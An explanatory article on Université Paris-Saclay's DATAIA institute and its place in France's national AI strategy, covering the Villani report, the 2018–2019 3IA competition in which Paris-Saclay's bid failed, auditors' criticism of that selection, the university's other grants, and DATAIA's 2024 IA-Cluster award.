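# Institut DATAIA Paris-Saclay and French national AI strategy after the Villani report

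## DATAIA's origins and the national AI strategy of 2018

DATAIA is the artificial intelligence institute of Université Paris-Saclay, a research university on and around the Saclay plateau, south of Paris. It connects mathematicians and computer scientists with researchers in law, economics and other social sciences. Companies bring problems to the university's laboratories through the institute's affiliate programme.

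DATAIA predates France's national AI strategy. The state chose the institute for funding in 2017, and President Emmanuel Macron announced the strategy in March 2018, drawing on a report by the mathematician and member of parliament Cédric Villani. The strategy introduced a new label for AI research centres, the 3IA (interdisciplinary institute of artificial intelligence). Four sites received it in 2019, but Paris-Saclay was not among them. DATAIA gained a national AI label only in 2024, when it became one of nine "IA-Clusters", the successors to the 3IA.

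### The award of 2017

DATAIA began as an entry in Instituts Convergences, a call for large interdisciplinary research institutes in any field. The French national research agency, the ANR, ran the call under the state's long-term investment programme, Investissements d'avenir. The ANR's *Appel à projets « Instituts Convergences »* lists eighteen projects from the second wave, which the jury ranked and sorted into three grades. DATAIA's entry, "I2-Drive" (the Interdisciplinary Institute for Data Research), came fourth and was one of five projects to receive the top grade, A+. Université Paris-Saclay was its coordinating establishment and Nozha Boujemaa its leader. Two other Paris-Saclay entries, both in biology, received lower grades. The list does not give the amount or duration of any grant.

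The winning title referred to data, and artificial intelligence entered the name when I2-Drive became DATAIA in 2017. Boujemaa, who became the institute's director, specialised in machine learning and image retrieval at Inria, the national research institute for computer science, and from 2010 to 2015 had run its Saclay centre, which steered DATAIA at its start. *Les experts de l'intelligence artificielle* (Institut DATAIA, 2018), a note to journalists of 5 April, reported that DATAIA had fourteen founding establishments and more than 130 researchers at launch. The experts it offered for interview worked at institutions including Inria, the atomic energy commission CEA, the engineering school CentraleSupélec and École polytechnique. One of them, Gaël Varoquaux, led the development of scikit-learn, a free machine-learning library that already had over half a million users.

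By the time the government had an AI strategy, Paris-Saclay already had a working institute with a director, a grant and members across much of the plateau. The note went out a week after Villani submitted his report and was clearly meant to present DATAIA's people as the ones to ask about it.

### What Villani's mission proposed for research

The government had given Villani his mission in September 2017. He sat in parliament for a constituency in Essonne, the département where DATAIA has its address, in Palaiseau. Marc Schoenauer, an AI researcher at Inria, was one of the people who assisted Villani with the mission. DATAIA listed Schoenauer among its experts a few days after the report appeared.

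The Mission Villani opened its chapter on research with the difficulty of keeping researchers in the public sector. Facebook and Google were opening or enlarging laboratories in Paris and hiring the researchers who would otherwise have trained the next generation. A new public researcher with eight years of higher education earned about 1.7 times the minimum wage. Those who stayed in public research spent a growing part of their time on grant applications, of which the ANR accepted around 12 per cent in 2016 and 2017. The mission also thought French research was too scattered across universities, elite graduate schools and national research bodies, and weak in interdisciplinary work and collaboration with industry.

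Its main remedy was a network of four to six 3IA institutes across the country. The mission described them in some detail:

- One or more existing institutions would lead each institute, preferably including a university or school, so as not to add yet another body to the French research landscape.
- Each institute would be interdisciplinary and would concentrate on a few fields of application already strong in its region.
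- Every researcher attached to it would teach at least one course a year.
- Companies would join at several levels of membership, with fees that varied with their size, and the state would match private money.
- Public funding would run for at least seven years and be renewable.

The mission wanted a two-stage call for proposals, with a short application followed by a full one, judged by a single independent international jury. It also wanted a spread of regions and subjects, and suggested using the first stage mainly to ensure this. Choosing the best applications could conflict with that aim, since they would not necessarily come from different places, and the mission left whoever ran the call to balance the two.

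Alongside the institutes, the mission proposed measures for researchers everywhere: at least doubling starting salaries, letting public researchers spend up to half their time in industry, training many more master's and doctoral students, and building a supercomputer for AI research. A national body would coordinate the network. The mission did not name this body in that passage, but suggested that a research institute devoted to technology transfer would be best suited. The description fits Inria, which was given the role.

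The mission did not assign any institute to a particular city in this plan. In a footnote on the call for proposals, it compared the procedure to the one for Instituts Convergences and remarked that DATAIA, the only such institute in the digital field, "ticks nearly all the same boxes as a 3IA institute", without specifying which criterion DATAIA did not meet. In the same chapter, it cited Université Paris-Saclay as an example of good teaching because its master's students devised AI challenges for undergraduates to solve.

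The footnote is the closest the report comes to an endorsement, but its significance is easy to overstate. Schoenauer's presence on both lists does not show that he wrote it. More importantly, the mission held that 3IA institutes would be legitimate only if an independent jury chose them. By that reasoning, an existing institute could have good grounds to apply without being entitled to selection.

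### The announcement and the bodies behind it

Macron presented the strategy at the Collège de France in Paris on 29 March 2018. According to *Stratégie nationale de recherche en IA* (Ministère de l'Enseignement supérieur et de la Recherche, 2018), he promised 1.5 billion euros of public money over the presidential term, including nearly 400 million for calls for projects and for challenges in disruptive innovation. The strategy centred on research. The state would support a network of institutes in "four or five places in France", a slightly narrower range than Villani's, and a programme of individual research chairs. Macron also took up the proposal to let public researchers spend up to 50 per cent of their working time on a private project, up from 20 per cent.

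The ministry's November 2018 document gives more detail on the plans for research. The government wanted France to rank among the world's top five countries in AI and first in Europe. It planned to raise the number of doctoral students the state supports each year from 250 to 500, give the ANR an extra 100 million euros for AI projects by 2022, and invest more than 170 million euros in computing jointly with the European Commission. The supercomputer went to a CNRS centre on the Saclay plateau, as a national facility rather than as part of DATAIA.

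Three bodies matter most for the institutes. The national coordinator for AI oversees the strategy and chairs its steering committee, but has a very small team, essentially one deputy. The post began in the prime minister's digital directorate in February 2018 and moved to the economy ministry in March 2020.

Inria coordinates the research part of the national AI strategy. Under the ministry's 2018 plan, it was to propose measures, supply scientific expertise, lead the 3IA network and report each year to a committee of ministries. In the early years, Inria was therefore both the steering partner of DATAIA and the coordinator of a national programme that DATAIA's university wanted to join. A letter of April 2024 extended Inria's remit to higher education in AI.

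The ANR, not Inria, ran the selection. It issues the calls, convenes an international jury, proposes recipients to the prime minister, signs the contracts, pays the grants and arranges reviews along the way. Much the same process had produced DATAIA in 2017.

In its second report on the national AI strategy, *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*, the French Court of Auditors (Cour des comptes, 2025) counted more than twenty bodies directly involved in the first phase. Their roles were not always explicit. The Court also found that the administration gradually stopped compiling progress indicators during those years and did not replace them until 2024.

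### Three phases and what they cost

The first phase of the strategy ran from 2018 to 2022 and mainly strengthened research. The government announced the second phase in November 2021 and carried it out mostly from 2023 to 2025, with the stated aim of spreading AI through the economy. Macron announced a third phase at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. Its goals included faster adoption of AI by companies.

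Official totals for the first two phases vary, partly because "spent" can refer to several stages of public accounting. The state programmes a budget, then commits money by signing agreements, and pays it out later, often over years. The Cour des comptes arrived at the following amounts, in millions of euros of state money:

| | Announced | Programmed | Committed | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 (2018–2022) | 1,500 | 1,527 | 1,272 | no reliable figure |
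| Phase 2 (2023–2025), at 30 June 2025 | 1,500 | 1,055 | 830 | 289 |

The auditors put commitments in the first phase at roughly 1.3 billion euros. This is an estimate, as the ministries had great difficulty reconstructing their accounts because the strategy had drawn on many existing funds and nobody had kept a full record. The figure for the second phase, 1.1 billion euros, is a budget, so the two are not directly comparable. By mid-2025 the state had paid out little more than a quarter of that budget.

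In the first phase, the government committed 588 million euros to research, nearly half the total and more than the 445 million it had planned. Support for the economy fell from a planned 390 million to 114 million, and higher education below the doctorate received none of its planned 128 million. This made the strategy lopsided for universities, which could win chairs, doctoral contracts and perhaps an institute, but had no dedicated money for the broader AI teaching that Villani's mission had wanted the same institutes to provide.

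The second phase was meant to correct this. About two-thirds of its budget, 688 million euros, went to research and higher education, which fits poorly with its stated aim. The budget for helping companies adopt AI was 10 million euros. Spending was slow because most programmes started one to three years after they were announced, and any investment above 15 million euros needed the prime minister's approval, which took several months. All the money came from France 2030, the 54-billion-euro investment plan of 2021. A much larger figure in circulation, 3.4 billion euros by the end of 2024, is an estimate of all AI commitments across France 2030, including those outside the strategy.

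By the auditors' reckoning, about a third of the recommendations that Villani's mission made in 2018 were still largely untouched in 2025.

### A plateau with two universities

While the state was designing its network of institutes, it was also dividing the Saclay plateau, where DATAIA was based. Successive governments had tried for years to turn the plateau, which was to hold around 15 per cent of French public research, into a single world-class scientific centre. In December 2014 the establishments there formed a federation called Université Paris-Saclay. It joined universities with grandes écoles, selective graduate schools that are separate from the universities and often answer to other ministries.

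The federation had trouble agreeing on how far to merge, and its provisional award under the state's "excellence initiative", with an endowment of 950 million euros, depended on the answer. It had to satisfy an international jury to keep the award, and in April 2016 the jury extended the trial period. In *Pour un Institut Polytechnique de France* (2018), Jean-Lou Chameau, president emeritus of the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), traced the division of the plateau to these difficulties. On 25 October 2017 Macron came to Saclay and asked for a second grouping, made up of five schools: École polytechnique, ENSTA ParisTech, ENSAE ParisTech, Télécom ParisTech and Télécom SudParis. His models were MIT, Caltech and the Swiss federal institute in Lausanne. He asked the two groups to go on working together, with the national research bodies as the link between them.

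Chameau, whom three ministers had asked to design the new institution, warned that the schools would lose doctoral funding that had come through Paris-Saclay if they separated. He said the new institution would need at least 7 to 10 million euros a year in state support. The schools formed Institut Polytechnique de Paris. A new Université Paris-Saclay replaced the federation on 6 November 2019.

The split came at an awkward time for DATAIA. Its founders had intended it for the whole plateau, and the president announced the split in the year of its award. Several of the experts it presented to journalists in April 2018 held posts at École polytechnique, which was by then leaving the federation. The government's competition for the 3IA institutes also took place during the separation, between the request for a second grouping and the creation of the new university. For some time, bodies of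 the old federation and of Institut Polytechnique de Paris jointly managed DATAIA.

The arrangement ended in January 2021, when the institute refocused on Université Paris-Saclay and took charge of the university's AI strategy. Bertrand Thirion, an Inria researcher in statistics and brain imaging, was now its director. In a March 2021 article, Université Paris-Saclay (2021) described DATAIA as a full part of the university, although the parties were still signing the agreement. Thirion added that the institute would keep working with colleagues at Institut Polytechnique de Paris and the business school HEC, whose AI projects he called complementary.

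This move cost DATAIA some of its original partners but gave it a clearer owner. In *Institut DATAIA*, an exhibitor profile for the WAICF trade fair in Cannes, the institute claims to mobilise over 1,200 researchers in 46 of the university's laboratories, compared with about 130 researchers at its launch. It did not define "mobilise" either time. A change in who counts as a member probably explains much of this ninefold increase, especially as the institute no longer includes École polytechnique.

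## The 3IA competition and the exclusion of Paris-Saclay

The competition for the 3IA label opened on 25 July 2018, when the research minister, Frédérique Vidal, and the head of the state's investment secretariat, Guillaume Boudy, announced a call for expressions of interest. Applicants had until 28 September to respond, about nine weeks that included the French summer holidays. The state promised 100 million euros by 2022 for a network of four or five institutes, according to the ANR's press release for the launch, *Appel à manifestations d’intérêt pour la constitution d’Instituts interdisciplinaires d’intelligence artificielle* (2018).

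### What applicants had to promise

The ANR's *Instituts interdisciplinaires d’intelligence artificielle* (2018) set out the rules and mentioned "typically 4 to 5" sites. Only a public university or research body could coordinate a bid. Each institute had to combine research on the core of AI, such as machine learning and symbolic reasoning, with work in areas that use several techniques together, such as robotics and computer vision. It also had to work on at least one application from a set list that included health, transport, defence and the environment.

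The state would pay at most a third of an institute's budget, for an initial four years. Applicants had to find the rest, one third from the public partners' own resources and one third from companies. The ANR allowed companies to commit 20 per cent at the time of application, with a realistic target of 33 per cent after three years. It expected each institute to have 100 to 200 staff and a total budget of 10 to 20 million euros a year.

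The ANR's *Précisions sur l'appel à manifestations d'intérêt 3IA* (2018), a set of clarifications for applicants, added that every letter of commitment had to state an amount. Applicants had until 12 October to send these letters. Money from local and regional authorities did not count towards the two thirds.

Several other conditions concerned people and places:

- The institute would award research chairs, full-time or part-time positions with their own money for doctoral students and equipment, and the jury had to approve the holders.
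- Researchers from the public partners would give half or all of their working time to the institute.
- The partners would at least double the number of students they trained in AI.
- The teams would eventually come together on one campus. The ANR refused to consider institutes organised as networks, though it accepted several campuses in the same metropolitan area if the applicants could justify them.

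First-round applications could be up to ten pages long, plus the CVs of researchers who committed to applying for a chair. The jury would grade and rank the applications. A steering committee under the research minister would then draw up a list, and the prime minister would choose from it the sites allowed to submit a full project.

The ANR's *Jury* lists thirteen members, all at institutions outside France, with Aude Billard of the Swiss federal institute in Lausanne as chair. The other members included Michael Jordan and Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Regina Barzilay of MIT.

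### The four institutes

The government published the shortlist on 6 November 2018, keeping four sites although it had room for five. The ANR's *Liste des projets proposés pour la seconde phase* gives their grades and lead bodies. The fields in the table below come from the French government's *Lancement de 4 Instituts Interdisciplinaires d’Intelligence Artificielle (3IA)* (2019), and the numbers of chairs from the Cour des comptes.

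| Institute | City | Grade | Lead body at selection | Main applications | Chairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRAIRIE | Paris | A+ | Inria | Health, transport, environment | 48 |
| ANITI | Toulouse | A+ | Université fédérale Toulouse Midi-Pyrénées | Transport, environment, health | 24 |
| MIAI | Grenoble | A | Université Grenoble Alpes | Health, environment, energy | 31 |
| 3IA Côte d'Azur | Nice | A | Université Côte d'Azur | Health, regional development | 47 |

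Institutes with higher grades did not always have more chairs. ANITI had the top grade but half as many chairs as PRAIRIE, while Côte d'Azur had almost as many as PRAIRIE despite its lower grade. The number of chairs is also a poor measure of an institute's size, because a chair could be part-time.

The Institut Pasteur's *Paris-based "PRAIRIE" project selected as an Interdisciplinary Institute of Artificial Intelligence (3IA)* names PRAIRIE's five academic founders (the CNRS, Inria, the Institut Pasteur, Université de Paris and PSL University) and sixteen companies backing it, including Google, Facebook and Microsoft. The ANR's list of jurors shows three with a second affiliation at Google, Facebook or Microsoft. Jurors had to follow the agency's rules on conflicts of interest, but the list does not record whether anyone withdrew when the jury discussed PRAIRIE. These affiliations are not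 evidence of favouritism, but a fuller public record would have addressed the question.

The Toulouse institute, ANITI, organised its research around building "hybrid AI", according to its slide presentation *Artificial & Natural Intelligence Toulouse Institute* (2020). Hybrid AI combines learning from data with explicit models and reasoning. The slides also record that, in the second round, Toulouse filed its detailed project on 19 February 2019 and went before the jury on 11 April.

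The government announced the labels on 24 April 2019. All four shortlisted sites received one, so the only eliminations happened in the first round. Paris-Saclay therefore lost on a ten-page application, before it could submit a full project.

By then the state was promising a minimum of 75 million euros over four years, less than the 100 million in the call. The partners' contributions brought the total to at least 225 million, an average of about 14 million a year per institute. The jury would review the institutes after two years, and the government could then adjust their funding.

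The state signed the funding agreements only in the summer of 2020, and the Cour des comptes dates the institutes' real start to 2021. Philippe Pradal, a member of parliament, gave an earlier date for the Nice institute, saying in a question at the Assemblée nationale that it had begun on 1 September 2019. The auditors probably meant the start of the actual work, and Pradal the formal opening. On either date, the institutes began well after the jury had read their plans.

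Inria estimates that over four years the 3IA network brought together more than 500 researchers, funded nearly 500 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, and trained over 13,000 people a year. Inria coordinates the programme and also led one of the four winning bids, so these estimates are not independent.

### What Paris-Saclay submitted

Little is known about the losing bid. Research Professional News reported after the November announcement that DATAIA, which it called Paris-Saclay's AI research hub, was not among the four institutes chosen. Seven years later, the Cour des comptes named the university as the unsuccessful candidate and did not mention DATAIA in connection with the bid. Neither source gave the bid's title, its partners or the jury's objections.

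The ANR had said it would publish the jury's final report, including an assessment of every application and the shortcomings of those rejected. Its published list has only the four successful projects. DATAIA may have written the Paris-Saclay application, or the university may have entered a broader project with DATAIA as one partner. No available source shows which, or gives the bid's name or members.

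Paris-Saclay's resources are better documented. In September 2018, the month of the deadline, Université Paris-Saclay's *L’Édition* (2018) counted 210 researchers working on AI and 250 students in related second-year master's courses. The number of researchers already exceeded the 100 to 200 staff that the ANR expected of an institute. The magazine also described Saclay-AI, a project funded with money from the Île-de-France region to create two computing platforms, one for basic research and one for companies. Under the ANR's rules, the region's contribution would not have counted towards the university's share of a 3IA budget.

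Gilles Bloch, the university's president, opened the issue with an editorial on AI. He called DATAIA's selection under Instituts Convergences a crucial step in uniting the university's forces, and said that Saclay-AI would complete it. He did not mention the 3IA competition, for which applications were due that month.

Lille was far more open about its defeat. The day after the results, the Université de Lille's *Les Hauts-de-France restent mobilisés autour de l’intelligence artificielle* (2018) announced that humAIn, the university's joint bid with the CNRS, Inria and Université d'Artois, had failed. The university put the result down to extremely strong competition, and the partners said they would carry on as a regional federation. They kept their research theme of AI systems that people can understand and accept, and their aim of doubling the number of AI students. The federation planned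 to seek support from the region and European funds for its work with companies.

In July 2021, the bulletin of the French AI association (AFIA, 2021) still had entries for humAIn and DATAIA alongside the four 3IA institutes, so both had survived without the 3IA label.

### The auditors' criticism of the jury

In its 2025 report, the Cour des comptes questioned the jury's selection method. It found that the jury had based its choices less on the applicants' structural qualities than on the features of their projects, and remarked that a private investment fund would have proceeded differently. The auditors thought the jury's approach might have led it to reject major universities such as Paris-Saclay.

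The auditors linked the criticism to the institutes' slow start. A research plan from 2018 could be out of date by 2021 in such a fast-moving field, and a large university with many laboratories is arguably better placed to change direction than a small team with a detailed plan. They also disliked the state's general habit of funding research through successive calls, each for a limited period, because it could scatter effort instead of building lasting centres.

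The argument about obsolescence is good. The claim about the jury is harder to reconcile with the ANR's rules, which on paper required it to weigh both the applicant and the project. Two of the eight first-round criteria, scientific output and the number of researchers of high international standing, concerned strengths that a site already had. Another, coverage of the different themes of AI, would tend to favour a large university. The rest dealt with the quality of the strategy, the plans for teaching and business, the partners' commitments and the budget.

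In April 2019, Boudy gave nearly the opposite account to the auditors'. He said the jury had identified the sites that were "the most advanced, the most visible" and had the most developed strategies. He was presenting the winners to the press, so he could be expected to praise them. The auditors interviewed about fifty people for their report and may have learned how the jury applied the criteria. But they offer no grades or jury documents to support this point, and say only that the method "may have" led to the exclusion.

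There is also a case for judging projects rather than reputation. The state asked for specific commitments of money, staff time and teaching, which a jury can compare between applicants and check again two years later. Judging by reputation would leave the jury much less to check and favour institutions that are already large. Villani's mission had wanted an independent jury so that the institutes would be seen as legitimate. Paris-Saclay had done well under a similar system in 2017, when another jury gave the future DATAIA its top grade.

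It is also unclear whether an assessment of institutions would have saved the bid. The merged university that the auditors could observe in 2025 did not exist in 2018. The jury would have seen a federation about to lose five of its schools, and an investor interested in structural qualities might well have hesitated. The auditors have shown a weakness in the design of the competition, mainly the long delay between plan and start, but not that the jury misjudged Paris-Saclay. Showing that would require the application or the jury's comments on it.

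The decision still mattered in the successor competition of 2023, where the four 3IA institutes skipped the preselection that other candidates had to pass, according to the ANR's *IA Cluster*.

### Other possible explanations

The division of the plateau is an obvious possible reason for the exclusion, though no source connects the two. Chameau submitted his plan for a separate polytechnic institute on 22 June 2018, and the 3IA call opened a month later. Paris-Saclay would have needed signed letters stating sums of money from partners that were then separating, and these could have been hard to get. A federal structure did not in itself disqualify a bid, since Toulouse's also came from a federation of institutions and received an A+, but Toulouse was not being split in two by order of the president, as Paris-Saclay was.

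Competition from central Paris may also have hurt Paris-Saclay's bid. Inria led PRAIRIE while also steering DATAIA, and it may have had to choose where to put its best researchers and its effort, though this too is conjecture. Inria also supported the Lille bid, so it evidently did not back only one candidate. A shortage of places cannot explain the outcome, since the government could have named a fifth institute. The government may have been reluctant to give two institutes to the Paris region. Villani's mission had recommended a geographical spread, and the four winners are in four different regions, but the ANR did not include location among its eight criteria.

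The requirement for a common campus could also have caused trouble. The university's map of its AI laboratories stretched from Versailles to Évry, with teams at Cachan and Thiverval-Grignon. The ANR was prepared to let groups working on applications stay at specialised sites, and several of Paris-Saclay's main computer science laboratories were already on the plateau. A bid built around those laboratories could probably have met the requirement, but including every member of the federation would have made this much harder.

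## How Paris-Saclay was funded outside the 3IA network

Paris-Saclay was rejected in 2018 and so did not receive the 3IA label or the grant that came with it, but the university could still apply to the strategy's other calls. By 2022 it had won research chairs, doctoral grants and a large teaching project. In 2024 DATAIA joined the former 3IA institutes under a common label and received one of the smallest awards.

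### Research chairs and doctoral grants

In April 2019, the month the government named the four 3IA institutes, the ANR opened a call for research and teaching chairs at sites outside them. Each chair funded a researcher to build a team around one project for four years. Sources differ slightly on how many chairs were awarded. Université Paris-Saclay reported 40 sharing 22 million euros, Inria's coordination team reported 41 in AfIA's *Bulletin No 113* (2021), and the Cour des comptes counted 43, including four co-funded by the defence innovation agency.

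DATAIA claims ten of the 40. In the AfIA bulletin, however, it mentioned sixteen winning projects from Saclay, whose holders it had invited to a launch day in September 2020. The larger figure probably covers the whole plateau, including the schools that had left for Institut Polytechnique de Paris. Éric Moulines, who later led that institution's bid to become an IA-Cluster, was among the winners. Ten is the safer figure for the university, which named all ten holders in 2021.

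Four of the ten chairs concerned the brain. Jean-François Mangin, for example, used images from more than 70,000 people to look for patterns in the folds of the cortex that might be early signs of psychiatric illness. Jean-Christophe Pesquet sought mathematical guarantees for the reliability of neural networks, and Laurence Devillers worked on the ethics of emotional interaction between people and machines. Thirion and Frédéric Chazal also held chairs. Chazal succeeded Thirion as DATAIA's director at the end of March 2021.

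The ten chairs would have brought in about 5.5 million euros at the national average of 550,000 euros each. The 3IA in Nice received 19 million euros for its first period, according to *Clusters IA* (2024), a dispatch from AEF info, a French news agency that covers education and research. The chairs also went to individuals with their own projects, so they strengthened the laboratories without giving DATAIA a budget to direct.

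In April 2020, the ANR granted 1.8 million euros to UDOPIA, the university's doctoral programme in AI, towards 30 three-year doctoral contracts. The first ten students arrived that October. The grant provided 60,000 euros per student, slightly less than the minimum gross salary in the university's call for applications, which was 1,758 euros a month, or about 63,300 euros over three years (Université Paris-Saclay, 2021). The university and partners such as CentraleSupélec, Inria and DATAIA had to pay the rest.

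The size of the programme is uncertain. The call specified at least 30 students over three years of recruitment, while DATAIA announced at least 60 in the AfIA bulletin, half of them funded by the university. DATAIA approved thesis topics, helped to recruit the students and advised them on courses. The topics ranged from learning theory to applications in health and the environment. They included "trusted AI", meaning methods that comply with data protection law and ethical requirements and can handle biased or corrupted data.

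AIDA, a project with IBM that began in 2019, involved more money. It was to develop AI tools for automating companies' operations, and seven of the university's laboratories took part. The state's investment programme contributed 12 million euros, and IBM and its industrial partners contributed 21 million. It is unclear how much of the state's money reached the laboratories, so the full 12 million cannot be counted as funding for Paris-Saclay.

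### Work with PRAIRIE

DATAIA worked with a 3IA institute even though it had not won the label itself. In September 2020 it set up the Paris unit of ELLIS (the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems), an AI research network, together with PRAIRIE, the 3IA in Paris, and SCAI, Sorbonne University's AI centre. The unit, the network's first in France, gave researchers and students from the three centres access to joint teaching, seminars and scholarships across Europe.

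The UDOPIA programme also had links to the 3IA network. Two of the four outside experts on its provisional selection committee for 2021, Sihem Amer-Yahia and Pierre Senellart, held chairs at the 3IA institutes in Grenoble and Paris.

### SaclAI-School

Paris-Saclay's next large grant was for teaching, which the 2018 strategy had not funded below the doctorate. Wassermann (2025), DATAIA's deputy director for research, writes in *The Institute of Artificial Intelligence at Paris-Saclay University* that SaclAI-School started in 2022 with a grant of 11.4 million euros to last until 2027. The money comes from a France 2030 scheme for "skills and jobs of the future", which set aside 200 million euros for AI. The 3IA institutes won funding for four projects under the same scheme.

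SaclAI-School brings together three universities, three grandes écoles, a foundation and CentraleSupélec's continuing-education company. It is meant to expand AI teaching from bachelor's to doctoral level, for specialists and students of other subjects, and to bring more women into the field. It also offers scholarships and tutoring. In 2021, only a little over 350 of the university's 12,000 master's students were on a course dedicated to AI or data science.

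The project also made DATAIA responsible for training from 2022. Until then, the institute had mainly funded and organised research, including thirteen projects by mid-2021. The new role mattered for its next application because the state wanted centres that did both.

### The IA-Cluster competition

By then France had two kinds of AI centre, the 3IA institutes and places such as DATAIA that did similar work without the label. In April 2023 the Cour des comptes advised the government to clarify their respective missions and strengthen the links between them. It also considered the 3IA institutes' four-year funding too short. The IA-Cluster label gave both kinds of centre the same status, and the auditors later said that it followed their recommendation. The government had first announced the clusters in November 2021, more than a year before this advice.

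The ANR published the call on 15 June 2023 and ran it in two rounds. The four 3IA institutes had their own round and submitted full bids at the end of September. The jury approved two of them after the first hearings and the other two in December, after they revised the scale of their plans.

DATAIA had to take the longer route for candidates outside the 3IA network, who had about a month to send a letter of intent. Sixteen did, and the ANR declared fourteen of the letters admissible. A committee of government officials and the jury's chairs then preselected candidates without hearing them. Eight candidates submitted full bids in November. After hearings in January 2024, the jury approved three bids, rejected three and asked for revised versions of the other two, which it accepted in April. All four 3IA institutes succeeded, compared with five of the sixteen other candidates, and Lyon was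 among those that failed.

Stuart Russell, who had sat on the 2018 jury, co-chaired the new one with Antoine Bordes, a vice-president of the defence company Helsing. The new jury had sixteen members, nine of them working in France, whereas the 2018 jurors had all come from institutions abroad. Several of the new jurors came from companies, including Thales, which also backed two of the winning bids. The ANR barred jurors with a conflict of interest from seeing the files concerned or joining the discussion.

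The jury also had a wider brief than in 2018. It graded each bid in nine areas, including teaching, governance, finance and environmental impact, and considered whether a site had the critical mass to teach and do research. These criteria came closer to covering the structural qualities that the Cour des comptes thought the 3IA jury had neglected.

Near the end of the process, the state cut the budget from 500 to 360 million euros and the length of the projects from seven years to five. Candidates had to submit additional documents, and an unplanned stage was added to the evaluation. The budget cut was 28 per cent on the ANR's figures, although the Cour des comptes put it at 20 per cent. Annual funding hardly changed, at about 71 million euros before the cut and 72 million after it, because the projects were shorter.

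### The awards

Macron announced the nine winners on 21 May 2024. The table lists the awards reported by the Cour des comptes, along with the private co-funding in each cluster's financial plan.

| Cluster | Lead institution | Award (million euros) | Share of total | Private co-funding | 3IA in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRAIRIE-PSAI | PSL University | 75 | 20.8% | 33% | Yes |
| MIAI Cluster | Université Grenoble Alpes | 70 | 19.4% | 36% | Yes |
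| Hi! PARIS Cluster 2030 | Institut Polytechnique de Paris | 70 | 19.4% | 43% | No |
| PostGenAI@Paris | Sorbonne University | 35 | 9.7% | 42% | No |
| ENACT | Université de Lorraine | 30 | 8.3% | 48% | No |
| DataIA-Cluster | Université Paris-Saclay | 20 | 5.6% | 220% | No |
| ANITI | Université de Toulouse | 20 | 5.6% | 20% | Yes |
| 3IA Côte d'Azur 2030 | Université Côte d'Azur | 20 | 5.6% | 222% | Yes |
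| SequoIA | Université de Rennes | 20 | 5.6% | 45% | No |

DATAIA's 20 million euros comes to 4 million a year, compared with 15 million a year for PSL, 14 million for Hi! PARIS and 7 million for Sorbonne. It is also slightly less than the average of about 4.7 million a year that a 3IA could expect under the 2019 promise.

AEF info reported the awards three days after the announcement but gave no official reason for the differences in amount. The ANR sent the jury's reports to the applicants but left the assessments out of its public account. The old 3IA label cannot explain the differences, since Toulouse and Nice had it and received no more than DATAIA, while Hi! PARIS received 70 million without it. Some candidates may have asked for more. Grenoble had requested nearly 100 million, so its 70 million is roughly what a uniform cut would have left, but there is no comparable figure for DATAIA.

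Since two of the private funding percentages exceed 100, they must be relative to the state's award rather than the whole budget. On that basis, companies pledged about 44 million euros to DATAIA, more than to PSL or Hi! PARIS and almost exactly as much as to Nice. Its backers included the energy company EDF, the drug company Servier and the engine maker Safran. DATAIA's 220 per cent reflects both strong industrial support and a small public grant. The same pledges would have equalled 63 per cent of Hi! PARIS's award.

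Nice is a useful comparison over the whole period because it had the 3IA label from the start and later received the same cluster award. Its two institute grants total 39 million euros. Paris-Saclay's chairs, doctoral grants and cluster award total about 27 million, or nearly 39 million with SaclAI-School. Paris-Saclay thus made up much of the difference, though largely with money for teaching, and it had to win four separate competitions to do so. These figures exclude the 2017 grant, for which no amount is available, and the IBM project.

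The plateau as a whole did better than its university because it also has Hi! PARIS, a cluster led by the business school HEC and the institution that broke away from Paris-Saclay. Together, Hi! PARIS and the university's own cluster received 90 million euros, a quarter of the total and more than any other single cluster. *Paris-Saclay 2035, leader en Europe* (Chaubard, Mostafavi and colleagues, 2026), a working group's plan for the area, lists both among the area's assets in AI. The group also thought outsiders had difficulty understanding the area's institutions, and the presence of two AI clusters on one plateau is a fair example of this problem.

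### The DataIA-Cluster at work

The new cluster consists of fourteen universities, schools and research bodies, plus CentraleSupélec's continuing-education company, a mathematics foundation and the Gustave Roussy cancer centre. In Université Paris-Saclay's *L’Institut DATAIA labellisé « IA-Cluster »* (2024), DATAIA's director, Frédéric Pascal, and his two deputies promised postdoctoral posts, joint theses and research chairs with several holders. The research would cover AI and its connections with mathematics, physics and medicine. They also planned to train teaching staff, recruit "attached professors" from industry, and attract foreign students with scholarships.

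The AI minister, Clara Chappaz, opened the cluster on 7 April 2025, almost eleven months after the award was announced. At the opening, the university named DATAIA's director, Pascal, its vice-president for AI (Université Paris-Saclay, 2025). The post covers the university's own use of AI and staff training, which gives Pascal a say in university policy well beyond the cluster.

That June, Wassermann described three kinds of research funding:

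- Three "synergy chairs", with topics and teams chosen in advance, cover models that need little data, the large "foundation models" behind generative AI, and AI for teaching on a large scale.
- "Modular chairs" of about 500,000 euros each are open to competition, with a first deadline in October 2025.
- A fund of 1 million euros supports small projects, at about 100,000 euros each, and working groups, at 10,000 euros each.

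Pascal told Science|Business, a research policy news service, that a synergy chair has three or four leaders so that senior researchers work with junior colleagues and people from other disciplines. Companies can join any chair by paying for extra research. The cluster has also added a master's degree in trustworthy AI, designed with industry, and support for start-ups through CentraleSupélec's incubator.

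In the most recent results, announced on 6 May 2026, CentraleSupélec (2026) reported the start of three modular chairs involving its staff. One concerns trade-offs between competing goals in machine learning, such as accuracy and fairness. Another, shared with Gustave Roussy, uses deep learning to study how mutations in blood-forming cells affect tumours. The third is meant to develop a mathematical account of attention, a central mechanism in large language models. Together they have just over 1 million euros for three years, or about 350,000 euros each, well below the sum in Wassermann's presentation. The school also said that two synergy chairs had recently been confirmed.

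These figures cover only chairs involving CentraleSupélec, so the cluster's total may be higher. 3IA Côte d'Azur (2025), which received an award of the same size, named fourteen chairholders and fellows in November 2025. Ten were renewals from its years as a 3IA, an advantage DATAIA did not have.

Through its *Nouvel appel à candidatures*, DataIA is also recruiting specialists from companies and national research bodies to teach on courses up to master's level, using real cases from their work.

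Wassermann counted over 800 permanent researchers and 450 doctoral students in the institute's laboratories, so the 1,200 "researchers" in its trade-fair profile probably included students.

### The auditors' verdict of 2025

The Cour des comptes judged the clusters a more lasting arrangement than the 3IA institutes. The clusters put universities in charge and combined research with teaching. Private co-funding was the clearest success. The call required at least 20 per cent, and every cluster except Toulouse exceeded that, most by a wide margin. These figures come from financial plans, so they show what companies promised rather than what they have paid.

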